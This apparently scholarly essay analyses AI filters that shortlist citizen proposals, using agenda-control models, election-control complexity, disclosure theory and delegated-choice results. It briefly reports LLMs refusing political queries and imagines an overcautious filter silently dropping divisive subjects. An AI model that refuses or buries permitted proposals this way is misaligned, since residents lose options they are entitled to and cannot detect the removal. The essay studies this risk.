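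Organizers tended to remove statements that people found irrelevant or unclear, rather than ones people opposed. Many of the removed statements would probably have won a simple yes-or-no vote, because 82% of all statements with at least ten votes from others had more agreement than disagreement, and the rejected ones met little extra opposition. But in a contest for 20 places, 9 points less agreement could easily make a statement lose.

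These 1,212 statements are not a random sample of what organizers reject. Statements that organizers removed immediately, or that strict moderation kept hidden throughout, never collected ten votes, so the comparison leaves out the statements about which the least is known. Organizers may also have looked at the early votes before deciding what to reject.

Organizers also repost some rejected statements in new wording. They can't edit what participants submit, so to change the wording they have to reject the statement and post a new version. When organizers added statements partway through a conversation, 9.8% of the additions nearly matched something a participant had written earlier, compared with 0.2% that nearly matched something a participant wrote later. An organizer who replaces a statement this way is using positive agenda control, and rejecting the original may leave its supporters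 no worse off.

A researcher could test an LLM filter without running a new vote. Across Bhatia and Sukthankar's five conversations, Mixtral would have rejected roughly 64 statements that moderators accepted and participants voted on. The researcher could use those votes to count how many of the 64 had majority support, and to check whether the ones that did appealed more to one opinion group. Bhatia and Sukthankar report only how well the model agreed with the moderators. Sixty-four statements are too few to detect a small lean toward one group, but Gelauff's collection is much larger.

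The Habermas Machine offers some evidence against the third premise. When Tessler and Bakker's team removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to groups' endorsement of the final statement. The discarded drafts would therefore have done worse on average with the same people. A filter that accurately predicts votes mostly discards proposals that would have lost. But the city didn't set up its filter to predict votes, and one that scores clarity or feasibility could easily remove proposals that residents would have liked.

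### How a machine differs from a party as a gatekeeper

Party leaders who block a bill have a reason to keep the existing policy, but an LLM may reject a proposal because of a pattern in its training data that nobody chose. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) notes that earlier research had traced political bias in language models to their training data. The arithmetic gives no reason to think such errors are less harmful than a deliberate strategy.

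In the earlier example with evenly spread policies, suppose there is one proposal to move each policy to the median at 0. The strategic gatekeeper at 0.4 blocks 80% of the proposals that would move policy left and none of the others, which gives an average outcome of 0.16. If a filter instead blocks the same number of leftward proposals at random, because something in their wording lowers their scores, the average outcome is 0.20. The filter doesn't compare each proposal with the policy it would replace, so it also leaves in place some extreme policies that the strategic gatekeeper would have allowed to be replaced.

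For a filter like this, the average outcome shifts by a quarter of the difference between the two rejection rates. The partisan gap measured for GPT-3.5 was 0.78 percentage points, which would shift the average by about 0.002, so a filter with errors of that size has almost no effect on policy in the model. In the example where the filter kept 12 proposals from one side and eight from the other, the rejection rates were 94% and 96%, so the shift is 0.005. That ballot is lopsided, but 20 proposals can change only a small part of what a city does in one year. The effect could build up if the filter made the same error every year.

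A filter's errors also need not favor one position. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested models from DeepSeek and OpenAI on 1,360 queries about subjects of political censorship in China. The DeepSeek model refused more of the queries about political parties, leaders, protest movements and human rights. A filter that avoided subjects like these would remove proposals from both sides and leave existing policy on those subjects in place. Outcomes might not move left or right on average, but they would stay further from what the median voter wants. From 1937 to 1960, the Democrats kept divisive subjects off the House floor to hold their party together. An overcautious filter could keep such subjects off a ballot without having any such purpose.

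The filter has no party, which removes a motive for blocking proposals but also a restraint. Public pressure can push House leaders into allowing a vote, but the filter loses nothing by refusing one, so any restraint has to come from the people who run it.

The people who design and install an AI filter may have aims even if the software has none. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a small number of decision-makers usually settle the important design choices in an AI system. The organization that installs the system then adds its own instructions. Small and colleagues report seeing human moderators on Polis remove "perfectly reasonable positions" for challenging the organizer's framing of the question. An LLM instructed to enforce the same framing could do this more consistently than a human moderator. In that case the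 organizer is the gatekeeper, and the model of a party with its own goals fits better than the model of a machine that makes mistakes.

Many cities could use the same LLM, whereas a House majority controls one chamber. Suppose 100 cities each have their own human screener, and half of the screeners act like a gatekeeper at 0.2 and half like one at −0.2. Each city's average outcome shifts by 0.04, but the shifts cancel out across the country, and a good idea that one city rejects may succeed in another. If all 100 cities instead use one model that acts like a gatekeeper at 0.2, every city's average outcome shifts by 0.04 in the same direction, and a type of proposal that the model tends to reject has little chance anywhere.

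No study has measured this effect directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The difference between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models suggests that cities could avoid some shared errors by using different suppliers. But all 18 LLMs in the study of summaries covered self-described minority opinions less well, so changing suppliers wouldn't remove that error. A shared model also has an advantage over 100 separate screeners, because researchers can test it once and its developer can correct it everywhere.

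### The case for filtering

Residents can't read everything. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 28 votes in the first session and left after about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten came back. Participants cast only about 2% more votes each in conversations with 10% more statements. If the city showed residents all 400 proposals, most would look at a small part of the list, and the order of the list would determine which part. The city is therefore choosing between different ways of selecting proposals.

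The city could let residents do the selecting. If 2,000 people, about as many as took part in Bowling Green, each voted on 28 proposals drawn at random from the 400, every proposal would get about 140 votes. That is enough to estimate its support to within about 8 percentage points, so the city could safely drop the clearly unpopular proposals and keep the rest for a closer look. When proposals are short, then, limited attention alone doesn't justify giving the job to an AI. Polis statements are no longer than 140 characters, and people answer each one in seconds, but proposals for a city budget can run to several pages, and few residents would read 28 of those.

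Small and colleagues argue that moderators have to remove violent or degrading statements because such statements keep other people from taking part fully. Reviewing statements by hand can harm the moderators, and Bhatia and Sukthankar cite research on post-traumatic stress and depression among those who regularly see such material. It also delays harmless statements if an organizer has to review every statement before anyone else sees it. Small and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an LLM holds back only statements that look abusive, a person reviews those, and everything else appears immediately. A harmless statement that the LLM holds back by mistake is then delayed rather than deleted, as long as the reviewer catches the error.

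Small and colleagues would have moderators remove nothing else. For years they had advised organizers to delete irrelevant and duplicate statements as well, but they changed their minds, partly because of how moderators had used that power. Few statements turned out to be truly off topic, and participants can pass on those. They would leave the rest to the software that decides what each participant sees next. But that software also selects statements, and its weights can make a statement almost invisible. Their approach replaces a moderator's judgment with a published formula, which is easier to examine but can still keep most voters from seeing a proposal.

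Duplicates are the hardest case. They are much more common than irrelevant statements, and people who keep seeing the same idea may leave before they reach a new one. In a list-only vote with 20 places, five versions of the parks proposal would push out four other ideas. But someone has to decide whether two proposals are the same, and slight differences in wording can change how people respond. Small and colleagues worry that moderators will keep the version that sounds most familiar to them, at the expense of people from marginalized communities who phrase things differently.

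Software can also misjudge which proposals are duplicates. Because Mixtral was poor at spotting them, Bhatia and Sukthankar recommend comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. But Small and colleagues found that the embeddings they tried were almost identical for a statement and its opposite. A filter using such embeddings could treat proposals to raise and to cut the parks budget as duplicates, and delete whichever arrived second.

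## How deleting options can decide which proposal wins

A filter that deletes one of two competing proposals helps the other. In a list-only vote, it can therefore sometimes determine which new policy wins, as well as protect the old one.

Suppose the median voter is at 0 on the scale from −1 to 1, the status quo is 0.9, and the filter chooses as if its ideal point were 0.4. Residents submit proposals at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The winner is the option that beats every other option, including the status quo, in a head-to-head majority vote. On a single line, that is the option closest to the median voter, so 0 wins if all four proposals reach the ballot. If the filter deletes 0 and 0.2, 0.4 wins.

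Plurality voting, in which each resident votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, gives the same results here. If residents' ideal points are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and each resident votes for the closest option, 0 wins on the full ballot with 55% of the vote, and 0.4 wins on the filtered ballot with about 78%.

The median voter does worse here than with a gatekeeper and an open floor, where the outcome was 0. When the status quo is 0.7, she does better with the filter, because it lets 0.4 through, while the gatekeeper allowed no change.

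### Why a large pool makes filtering almost as good as proposing

A setter, who writes the only proposal on the ballot, would also get 0.4 in this example. The filter did as well as the setter because a resident happened to submit 0.4. With enough submissions, one will usually be close to 0.4.

If n submissions fall at random along the line, the nearest one to 0.4 is about 1/(n + 1) away on average, or about 0.05 with 20 submissions and 0.0025 with 400. The line is 2 units long, and the stretch within a distance d of 0.4 covers 2d of it. A single submission therefore lands outside that stretch with probability 1 − d, and all n do with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Adding up that probability over every possible d gives the average distance of 1/(n + 1), apart from a tiny correction for the ends of the line.

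The filter falls a little further behind when the median voter won't accept 0.4. From a status quo of −0.2, where the setter gets 0.2, the filter needs a submission just below 0.2, and the nearest one on that side is about 0.09 away on average with 20 submissions. With status quos spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average outcomes are:

| Who controls the agenda, with an ideal point of 0.4 | Average outcome |
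|---|---|
| Gatekeeper facing an open floor | 0.16 |
| Filter with 5 submissions and a list-only vote | 0.25 |
| Filter with 20 submissions and a list-only vote | 0.30 |
| Setter | 0.32 |

The city gave its filter only negative agenda control, but a large pool of submissions and a vote limited to its list turn that into something close to positive agenda control. Inviting more submissions gives the filter more to choose from. It also gives the filter more to delete, but the city's instructions already require it to leave out 380 of the 400 submissions. If all 400 concerned one budget and lay evenly along the line, the filter would need to leave out only about 160 of them for the proposal at 0.4 to win.

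The filter still can't do everything a setter can, because somebody has to submit the winning proposal. If every submission lies to the left of 0.1, the filter can't move policy to 0.4. The people who run the filter could ask a friend to submit a proposal there, but they would then be proposing as well as filtering.

The winner also has to beat the status quo, and a setter faces the same limit. When the status quo is 0.3, the median voter prefers it to 0.4. A majority prefers only policies between −0.3 and 0.3 to the status quo, and all of these are further from the filter's ideal point than the status quo is. The filter therefore does best by blocking every proposal that could win, as the ordinary gatekeeper would. Ali and colleagues similarly describe a setter's last proposal as her favorite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default, and the filter makes the same choice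 from fewer policies.

The status quo affects how precisely the filter must know the median voter's position. If the status quo is 0.9 and the filter leaves 0.4 as the only proposal on the subject, 0.4 wins as long as the median voter is to the left of 0.65. But if the status quo is −0.2, a proposal at 0.2 fails when she is even slightly to the left of 0, so a filter that wrongly places her to the right of 0 ends up with the status quo.

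### Control by deleting candidates

Computer scientists study this problem as control by deleting candidates, where a candidate can be a person, a proposal or any other option. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced it in 1992 in *How hard is it to control an election?* They imagined a chair who knows every voter's preferences and can disqualify a limited number of candidates to make a favorite win. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added a chair who only wants to stop one candidate. This chair can't delete that candidate, since that would make the task trivial.

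In this literature, a voting rule is immune if deleting options can never achieve the chair's goal. It is vulnerable if deletions sometimes can and a fast method exists for finding ones that work. It is resistant if deletions sometimes can but the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as the number of options rises. "Resistant" therefore describes how hard it is to find deletions that work, and an election under a resistant rule may still have many of them.

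| Voting rule | Making a chosen option win | Stopping the winner without deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the option with the most first choices wins | Possible, hard to compute | Possible, hard to compute |
| Approval: residents vote for as many options as they like | Possible, easy to compute | Impossible |
| Condorcet: the winner must beat every other option one-on-one | Possible, easy to compute | Impossible |

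*Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) covers two more rules. Maximin, which judges each option by its worst one-on-one result, is easy to control in both ways. Bucklin voting, which adds in second choices, then third choices and so on until some option has a majority, is hard to control in either way.

Some cases are easy because the chair can tell which options keep her favorite from winning. Under approval voting, she deletes every other option with at least as many votes as her favorite. Under the Condorcet rule, she deletes every other option that her favorite doesn't beat, as the filter did with 0 and 0.2.

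Approval and Condorcet voting are immune in the last column because an option that wins against a full list also wins against any shorter list that includes it. This wouldn't protect the city's residents, because the filter could delete the winner itself. The result for approval voting also depends on residents approving the same options whatever else is on the ballot. In practice, a resident who sees only distant options may approve one she would otherwise have rejected.

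Under any ordinary voting rule, a chair who can delete as many options as she likes can make any option win by deleting all the others. Hemaspaandra and her coauthors point out that an option alone on the ballot wins under all three of these rules. In the city, the filter can't delete the status quo, so the proposal it favors must at least beat the status quo.

Deleting options is also much more powerful than choosing the order of votes. In the real voting data that Bredereck and colleagues searched, changing the order could make, on average, at most 3.5% of the losing options win under the amendment procedure and 16% under the successive procedure. Unlimited deletions could make any of them win under approval or Condorcet voting.

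### Deleting an option that was going to lose

Under plurality voting, a filter can change the winner by deleting an option that had no chance of winning. Suppose 100 residents choose among two library projects and two park projects. Fifty-two prefer both library projects to both park projects, and the other 48 prefer both park projects to both library projects.

| Project | Votes on the full ballot | Votes without the skate park |
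|---|---|---|
| Branch library | 29 | 29 |
| Playground | 26 | 48 |
| Mobile library | 23 | 23 |
| Skate park | 22 | – |

If the filter deletes the skate park, the skate park's supporters switch to the playground, which wins even though a majority prefers the branch library. A filter could cause this by accident while removing duplicates. If it merges the two parks but not the two libraries, the playground wins. If it merges both pairs, the branch library wins by 52 to 48.

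City budget votes add a complication because they fund several projects with different costs. Cities most commonly use approval ballots, take the projects in order of votes and fund each one that still fits within the budget. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, give a small example with a budget of 2:

| Project | Cost | Votes | Result on the full ballot | Result without A |
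|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | Funded | – |
| B | 2 | 2 | Doesn't fit | Funded |
| C | 1 | 1 | Funded | Doesn't fit |

Project C loses its funding although nobody deleted it or changed a vote. Approval voting is therefore no longer immune once projects compete for a budget. A filter could stop C by deleting an unrelated project that is popular and cheap.

In real budget votes, a few deletions are often enough to change the result. *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Schierreich and Sornat, 2026) cites an analysis of city data in which, for most losing projects, getting funded rarely required more than ten deletions. Analysts calculate these counts from the actual ballots after the vote, and Faliszewski and colleagues intend them to show people whose projects lost how close they came. The city's filter has to choose its deletions before anyone votes,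 but it makes 380 of them.

### Why computational hardness is weak protection

Plurality can be easy to control when there are few options, even though the problem is NP-complete, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as the number of options grows. With 20 options, there are 524,288 sets of deletions that keep a given favorite on the ballot, and a computer can try them all quickly.

That approach stops working with hundreds of options, and experiments suggest that computational hardness becomes an obstacle with far fewer. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) reports computer searches through randomly generated plurality elections. With 16 candidates and 128 voters, the search found a successful set of deletions in 328 of 500 elections and showed that none existed in the other 172. With 32 candidates, it found one in 124 to 252 of 500 elections,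 depending on the number of voters, and ran out of time on the rest.

Real preferences can be easier to exploit than random ones. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) prove in *The Shield that Never Was* that control by deleting candidates becomes easy under plurality when voters have single-peaked preferences, as they do about the parks budget. They caution that this model is extreme, because many issues have more than one dimension and even on a simple issue a few voters may care about something else.

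Budget votes have a similar loophole. Under the usual rule of funding the most popular projects that fit, finding the right deletions can be hard even with only two voters, but the proof uses enormous project costs with many significant digits. The problem becomes easy when costs are small whole numbers, and Schierreich and Sornat note that real costs are often multiples of a round figure such as €100,000. Under Phragmén and Equal Shares, two rules that aim to represent voters more proportionally, the problem remains hard even when every project costs the same. Schierreich and Sornat also prove that no fast method can reliably come close to the smallest number of deletions needed, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. They still recommend calculating the exact number, because it is usually small in practice.

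The number of voters has a less consistent effect. *Elections with Few Voters* (2014) finds that with few voters, a chair can easily work out how to stop a particular candidate under every voting rule the paper covers. Working out how to make a particular candidate win can still be hard. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) cites a proof that this is NP-hard with only 26 voters under Copeland's rule, which counts one-on-one victories.

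The hardness results also apply to a chair who has one favorite and can delete only a limited number of options, which is a harder task than the city's filter has. A filter that would accept any of several outcomes, and has to delete 95% of the options anyway, can put one of its favorites on the ballot with 19 unpopular proposals.

A filter might also have to decide on each submission as it arrives. *The Complexity of Controlling Candidate-Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) models this with a university department whose faculty rank job candidates after each visit. The department's chair can scare off a few candidates, for example by telling them their office would be a shared closet in the basement, but she must do so before the next one arrives. Under plurality, she can quickly compute whether to scare off the current candidate, even though the ordinary problem,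 with all candidates known in advance, is NP-complete.

This is less bad for voters than it sounds. The method checks whether the chair can guarantee a good result no matter how the later rankings turn out. Often she can't, because a later candidate she can't remove might come first on every ballot.

A lack of information about how people will vote is therefore a better safeguard than the difficulty of calculating which proposals to delete. The chair in these voting models knows every voter's preferences. An AI filter would have to predict them, although the Habermas Machine already predicts how participants will rank its drafts.

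### When a filter only leans one way

Even a filter with no goal may reject one kind of proposal more often than another. Suppose residents submit 500 proposals of each of two kinds, and the filter passes 90% of one kind and 60% of the other. That leaves 450 of the first kind and 300 of the second, a split of 60 to 40. If the remaining proposals go through another filter with the same pass rates, the split becomes 69 to 31.

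The split depends on the ratio between the pass rates. Rates of 6% and 4% also give a 60 to 40 split, which is why the earlier ballot had 12 proposals from one side and eight from the other. But the two filters could affect policy very differently, because the shift in the average outcome depends on the difference between the rates. By the earlier formula, the shift is 0.075 for rates of 90% and 60%, 15 times as large as for rates of 6% and 4%.

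The share of proposals a filter passes limits how far it can change their mix. If it passes a share p by a fixed rule, each type of proposal that gets through becomes 1/p times as common as before. The relative entropy, a standard measure in information theory of how much one distribution differs from another, is then log₂(1/p) bits, the maximum for that share. A filter that acts partly at random shifts the mix less, and one that acts entirely at random doesn't shift it.

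The filter that passes 90% of one kind of proposal and 60% of the other passes 75% overall, so it could shift the distribution by at most 0.42 bits. The change from an even split to 60–40 is a shift of only 0.03 bits, so most of what the filter removes doesn't affect the balance between the two kinds.

The same limit can be expressed in terms of policy. Suppose the proposals' positions follow a bell curve and the filter keeps only those furthest to the right:

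| Share kept | Shift in bits | Shift in the average position, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 5% (20 of 400) | 4.3 | 2.1 |

The average shifts this far only if the filter ranks proposals purely by position. If it ranks them by a quality score that has a correlation of 0.1 with position, the average moves a tenth as far, or 0.2 standard deviations when the filter keeps 5% of proposals.

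Neither bits nor averages can tell the city who will win the vote. Suppose a large number of submissions on one subject lie evenly from −1 to 1, the median voter is at 0, and the status quo is 0.9. The winner is the remaining proposal closest to 0:

| What the filter deletes | Shift in bits | Average position on the list | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything to the left of 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
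| Everything from −0.4 up to, but not including, 0.4 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the filter deletes every proposal on the left, residents see a very lopsided list, but the result doesn't change because the median voter's favorite is still there. If it deletes the proposals in the middle instead, the list still has equal numbers on both sides and the same average, but the winner moves to the filter's ideal point.

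A slight lean does little harm in a vote like this. If the ballot has 12 proposals scattered at random to the right of the median and 8 to the left, the winner will be about 0.05 from the median on average. It will be on the right 60% of the time, so the average outcome shifts right by about 0.01. With only two or three proposals on a subject, a single mistaken rejection can matter much more.

To move the winner as far as 0.4, the filter has to remove every proposal near the median, because any that survives will win. If it deletes the 160 central submissions one by one and has a 1% chance of missing each, there is an 80% chance that at least one gets through. The city's instruction to pick 20 makes it easier to keep central proposals off the ballot. If each of the 20 has a 1% chance of being a central proposal that the filter misjudged, there is only an 18% chance that the ballot contains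 one.

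## What people can infer when they do not see the deleted options

Residents can't detect a filter's deletions by checking whether the ballot looks balanced. When the city's filter removes the proposal to raise parks spending to $6 million, the resident who wrote it may be the only one who knows about it. By contrast, a bill blocked in the House stays on the public record, and its sponsor can complain to reporters.

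### The second face of power

Scholars of city politics argued over a similar problem in the 1960s. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, noted that sociologists who studied American communities kept finding power in a few hands, while political scientists kept finding it widely spread. The political scientists' best-known study was Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), which covered urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven. Dahl counted people as influential if they successfully initiated policies, and he found that different people led in each area.

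Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl's method covers only the issues that come up for decision. A group may also have power because it can confine public decisions to safe issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures. They called this the second face of power, and its results became known as nondecisions. Dahl's method would miss the city's filter completely because the filter never initiates proposals. A researcher who traced the winning proposals back to the people who wrote them might find residents from every neighborhood and conclude that power was widely spread.

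Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, and he blamed the concept. He argued that it involves unrealistic assumptions about political life and requires data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the data researchers can collect don't support sensible conclusions. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept doesn't distinguish issues that somebody covertly keeps off the agenda from issues that never arise because of a more general bias in the community.

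One reply to the complaint about data is to compare places. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighboring, badly polluted steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the reputation of U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary and hardly had to intervene. A missing issue is easier to notice when a similar town has already dealt with it, although other differences between the towns could also explain the delay.

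Wolfinger's complaint about data applies less to an AI filter, because all 400 submissions are in a file and whoever runs the filter can compare them with the 20 on the ballot. Residents can do so only if the city publishes the file. Debnam's distinction still matters to them, because they can't tell from the ballot alone whether the filter removed a subject or nobody raised it. Even the full file would omit ideas that residents didn't submit because they expected a rejection.

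### When silence is bad news

Hiding information can fail even if nobody can check what was withheld. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981 for a sender who holds evidence and a receiver who reacts to what the sender discloses. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the classical result, in which the sender voluntarily discloses everything. Economists call this unraveling.

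Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5 million. The owner has an audited valuation, which she can show or withhold but can't forge, and buyers know she has it.

1. If buyers read nothing into silence, they offer a silent owner the average, $3 million. Owners of companies worth $4 or $5 million do better by showing their valuations.
2. A silent owner's company must then be worth $1, $2 or $3 million, so buyers offer $2 million, and the owner of a $3 million company shows her valuation.
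3. That leaves $1 or $2 million. Buyers offer $1.5 million, and the owner of a $2 million company shows hers.
4. Only the owner of a $1 million company has nothing to gain by speaking up, so buyers offer a silent owner $1 million.

The buyers in this example know that the owner has a valuation and wants a high price, so they can respond to silence by paying less. Unraveling may not happen in other settings. *From Design to Disclosure* considers, for instance, a buyer who can disclose how much she values something before the seller names a final price. In the broad class of games the paper studies, the possible outcomes include partial disclosure and no disclosure.

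If residents know that somebody proposed $6 million for parks but don't see it on the ballot, they can conclude that the filter removed it. But they can't respond as the buyers did, because they can't vote for the missing proposal and the software loses nothing when they distrust it. They can only complain or press the city to change the filter.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that senders can still benefit from hiding bad information when they may have had nothing to show. Suppose that half of all owners never had a valuation done and can't prove that they lack one. Their companies are worth $3 million on average, so silence is a weaker sign of low value. Owners who know that their companies are worth $1 or $2 million now stay silent too, and buyers offer every silent owner about $2.57 million, the average value of the silent group's companies. The owner of a $1 million company gains about $1.57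 million by hiding its value. If only 10% of owners lack a valuation, the only informed owners who hide are those with $1 million companies, and the offer falls to about $1.71 million.

The city is closer to Dye's case. Residents know there were 400 submissions, but a parks proposal may be missing because nobody wrote one. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) belongs to related research on senders who hold an unknown number of pieces of evidence and can pick which to disclose. The filter is in a similar position on any one subject, because residents don't know how many proposals it received on that subject.

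Limited space on the ballot is another innocent explanation for a removal. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) unifies many models of withheld evidence by treating every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that only the sender observes. Including a proposal on a ballot of 20 has such a cost, because it displaces another proposal. Residents who can't judge how strong the competition for places was can't tell a biased removal from an ordinary one.

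All of this assumes that people draw the right conclusions from silence, and many don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information. The senders revealed favorable information and withheld the unfavorable. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate.

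Residents don't get that feedback, since they never learn what the filter removed. They also have a harder problem than the receivers in the game, who knew the sender had something to reveal. But a group whose proposals keep disappearing may pay more attention than people playing a game in a laboratory. My guess could be wrong in either direction for a particular city, and no experiment on AI filters seems to settle the question.

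### How suspicion builds up over several issues

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the filter always removes proposals to cut spending, and that otherwise it passes them all. On any given issue, she thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody submitted such a proposal. She checks the list for one issue and finds none. A filter that removes them all was certain to produce that result, while an unbiased filter had a 50% chance of producing it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a new probability of

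0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

Her odds that the filter is biased start at 1 to 9. Each list without a spending cut doubles the first number, because such a list is twice as likely under the biased filter. After five such lists on independent issues, the odds are 32 to 9, or a probability of about 78%. A single spending cut on any list would reduce her suspicion to zero, because the only biased filter she is considering removes every spending cut.

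A filter that removes only some of these proposals is harder to catch:

| Issues in a row with no such proposal | Suspected filter removes all | Removes half | Removes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 78% | 46% | 22% |
| 10 | 99% | 87% | 41% |

Long runs of absences also become less likely when the filter lets some proposals through, and each proposal that appears lowers suspicion. If the filter removes half of them, she should expect to find a spending cut on about three of twelve issues. Finding three would leave her suspicion at only 35%.

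Dye's point applies here because these figures depend on how likely it was that somebody submitted a proposal. If she had been 90% sure of a submission on each issue, a single absence would have raised her suspicion to 53%. If she had thought the chance was 10%, five absences would have raised her suspicion to just 16%.

The calculation also overstates how much residents can infer, because it assumes that an unbiased filter passes everything, while the city's filter can keep only one submission in twenty. If an unbiased filter passes 5% of spending cuts, she would find none on 97.5% of issues. Finding none on five issues would then raise her suspicion from 10% to 11%, and she would need about 137 such issues to reach 78%.

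Someone whose proposal was rejected knows that it existed, but with odds like these, a single rejection is also weak evidence of a biased filter. Proposers can learn more by comparing results. If 60 people who proposed spending cuts found one another and discovered that none of their proposals had made the ballot, they could reasonably put the chance of a biased filter at about 71%.

Residents could become too suspicious if they treat related absences as independent. If the people who favor spending cuts either submit proposals on all five issues or submit none that year, five absences are no stronger evidence than one, and suspicion should stay at 18%.

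The other is to choose the pattern after seeing the ballot. If the filter passes everything, a given kind of proposal has a 1 in 32 chance of being absent from all five issues. Someone who looks through 32 kinds should therefore expect to find about one missing by luck. If she began with a 10% suspicion that the filter removes one of the 32 kinds, but didn't know which, finding exactly one missing leaves her suspicion at 10%.

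### Setting rules without seeing the alternatives

Residents who can't tell what the filter removed can still set rules for what it may put forward. Armstrong and Vickers (2010) analyze this problem in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. In their model, a principal sets the rules and an agent with different preferences chooses a project. The principal can verify the chosen project's characteristics but doesn't know which other projects were available.

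Their original example, explained in a 2008 working version, was merger policy. Suppose a firm can propose a merger that raises its profits by 10 and costs consumers 2, or one that raises its profits by 6 and benefits consumers by 4. A regulator who cares about the combined gain prefers the second, which yields 10 rather than 8. But if the regulator approves any merger with a positive total, the firm will propose the first. If it approves only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm has to propose the second. The stricter rule does worse when only the first merger is available, because the regulator then turns down a gain of 8. If the first is always available, the stricter rule is better on average only when the second is available more than 80% of the time.

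Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that he would like. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that he barely prefers to no project at all, and the agent may then choose one that the principal likes much more. The rule should be strictest for the projects that the agent likes best.

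The principal's standard for accepting a project should generally also be stricter when the agent has more projects to choose from. In one of their examples, a project is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent and between −1 and 1 to the principal, with all combinations equally likely, and the principal cares only about his own payoff. If the agent has μ projects on average, the principal should accept one worth u to the agent only if it is worth at least μu/(4 + μu) to him. For the agent's ideal project (u = 1), the minimum is 0.33 when there are two projects on average and 0.83 when there are twenty. A principal who forgot that the agent had alternatives would accept any project worth more than zero to him.

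The same logic applies to the filter at 0.4, with the median resident at 0 and the status quo at 0.9. Without a rule, the filter leaves a proposal near 0.4 on the ballot. Suppose the city can estimate the median resident's position and allows only proposals within 0.1 of it. The filter still prefers any of those to the status quo, so it leaves one on the ballot if anyone submitted one.

| Random submissions on the subject | Chance that one qualifies | Average distance from the median's ideal point, no rule | With the rule |
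|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The strict rule hurts the median resident when there are few submissions and helps her a lot when there are many, but the city has to stick to it. If the filter reports that nothing qualified, residents would rather have 0.4 than keep 0.9, and anyone screening proposals who expects them to give in has no reason to pass a closer one. Armstrong and Vickers stress that their result depends on this kind of commitment. If the filter is software that follows a fixed scoring pattern and doesn't respond to incentives, the city would also need to apply the limit before the filter ranks the submissions. Otherwise the filter might fill its list with proposals that the rule disqualifies.

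A principal can do better if he knows how many projects exist. If there are exactly two, he can demand to see both and choose for himself. Armstrong and Vickers consider such certainty implausible in practice, and the demand also fails if the agent can invent projects to make up the number. The city knows that it received 400 submissions, but residents don't have time to read them.

People may not need to read many proposals. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2022) look for the rule that minimizes the principal's worst-case regret, which is the most he could lose compared with choosing his favorite from everything available. They find that he does better if the agent can propose several projects, and that two are enough: the one the agent wants to propose and the one the principal would like best.

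Suppose a company division has a favorite project worth 10 to the division and 2 to headquarters, and a second project worth 4 to the division and 8 to headquarters. If headquarters approves the favorite half the time when the division submits it alone, the division expects 5 and hides the second project, which would give it only 4. Headquarters then expects 1. If the division submits both, headquarters can choose the favorite one time in six and the second project the rest of the time. The division still expects 5, and headquarters now expects 7.

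This rule requires headquarters to leave some choices to chance, and Armstrong and Vickers find it hard to imagine anyone committing to that in practice. Guo and Shmaya in effect answer this objection with the example of university hiring, where departments can never be sure that the administration will approve a candidate. A city could use the simpler half of the idea by having the filter forward two proposals on each subject. One would be the proposal it scores highest, and the other would be the one it predicts most residents would prefer, which is useful only if the prediction is good.

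Simple rules can also work fairly well with a single proposal. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reviews a 2018 result by Jon and Robert Kleinberg that a threshold rule gives the principal at least half the average value he would get if he could see every option. The guarantee rises to about 63% when all the options' values come from the same distribution. But the principal must know the distributions and be able to verify each proposal's value. If he can't verify it and can only rule options in or out beforehand, no rule guarantees him any fixed share.

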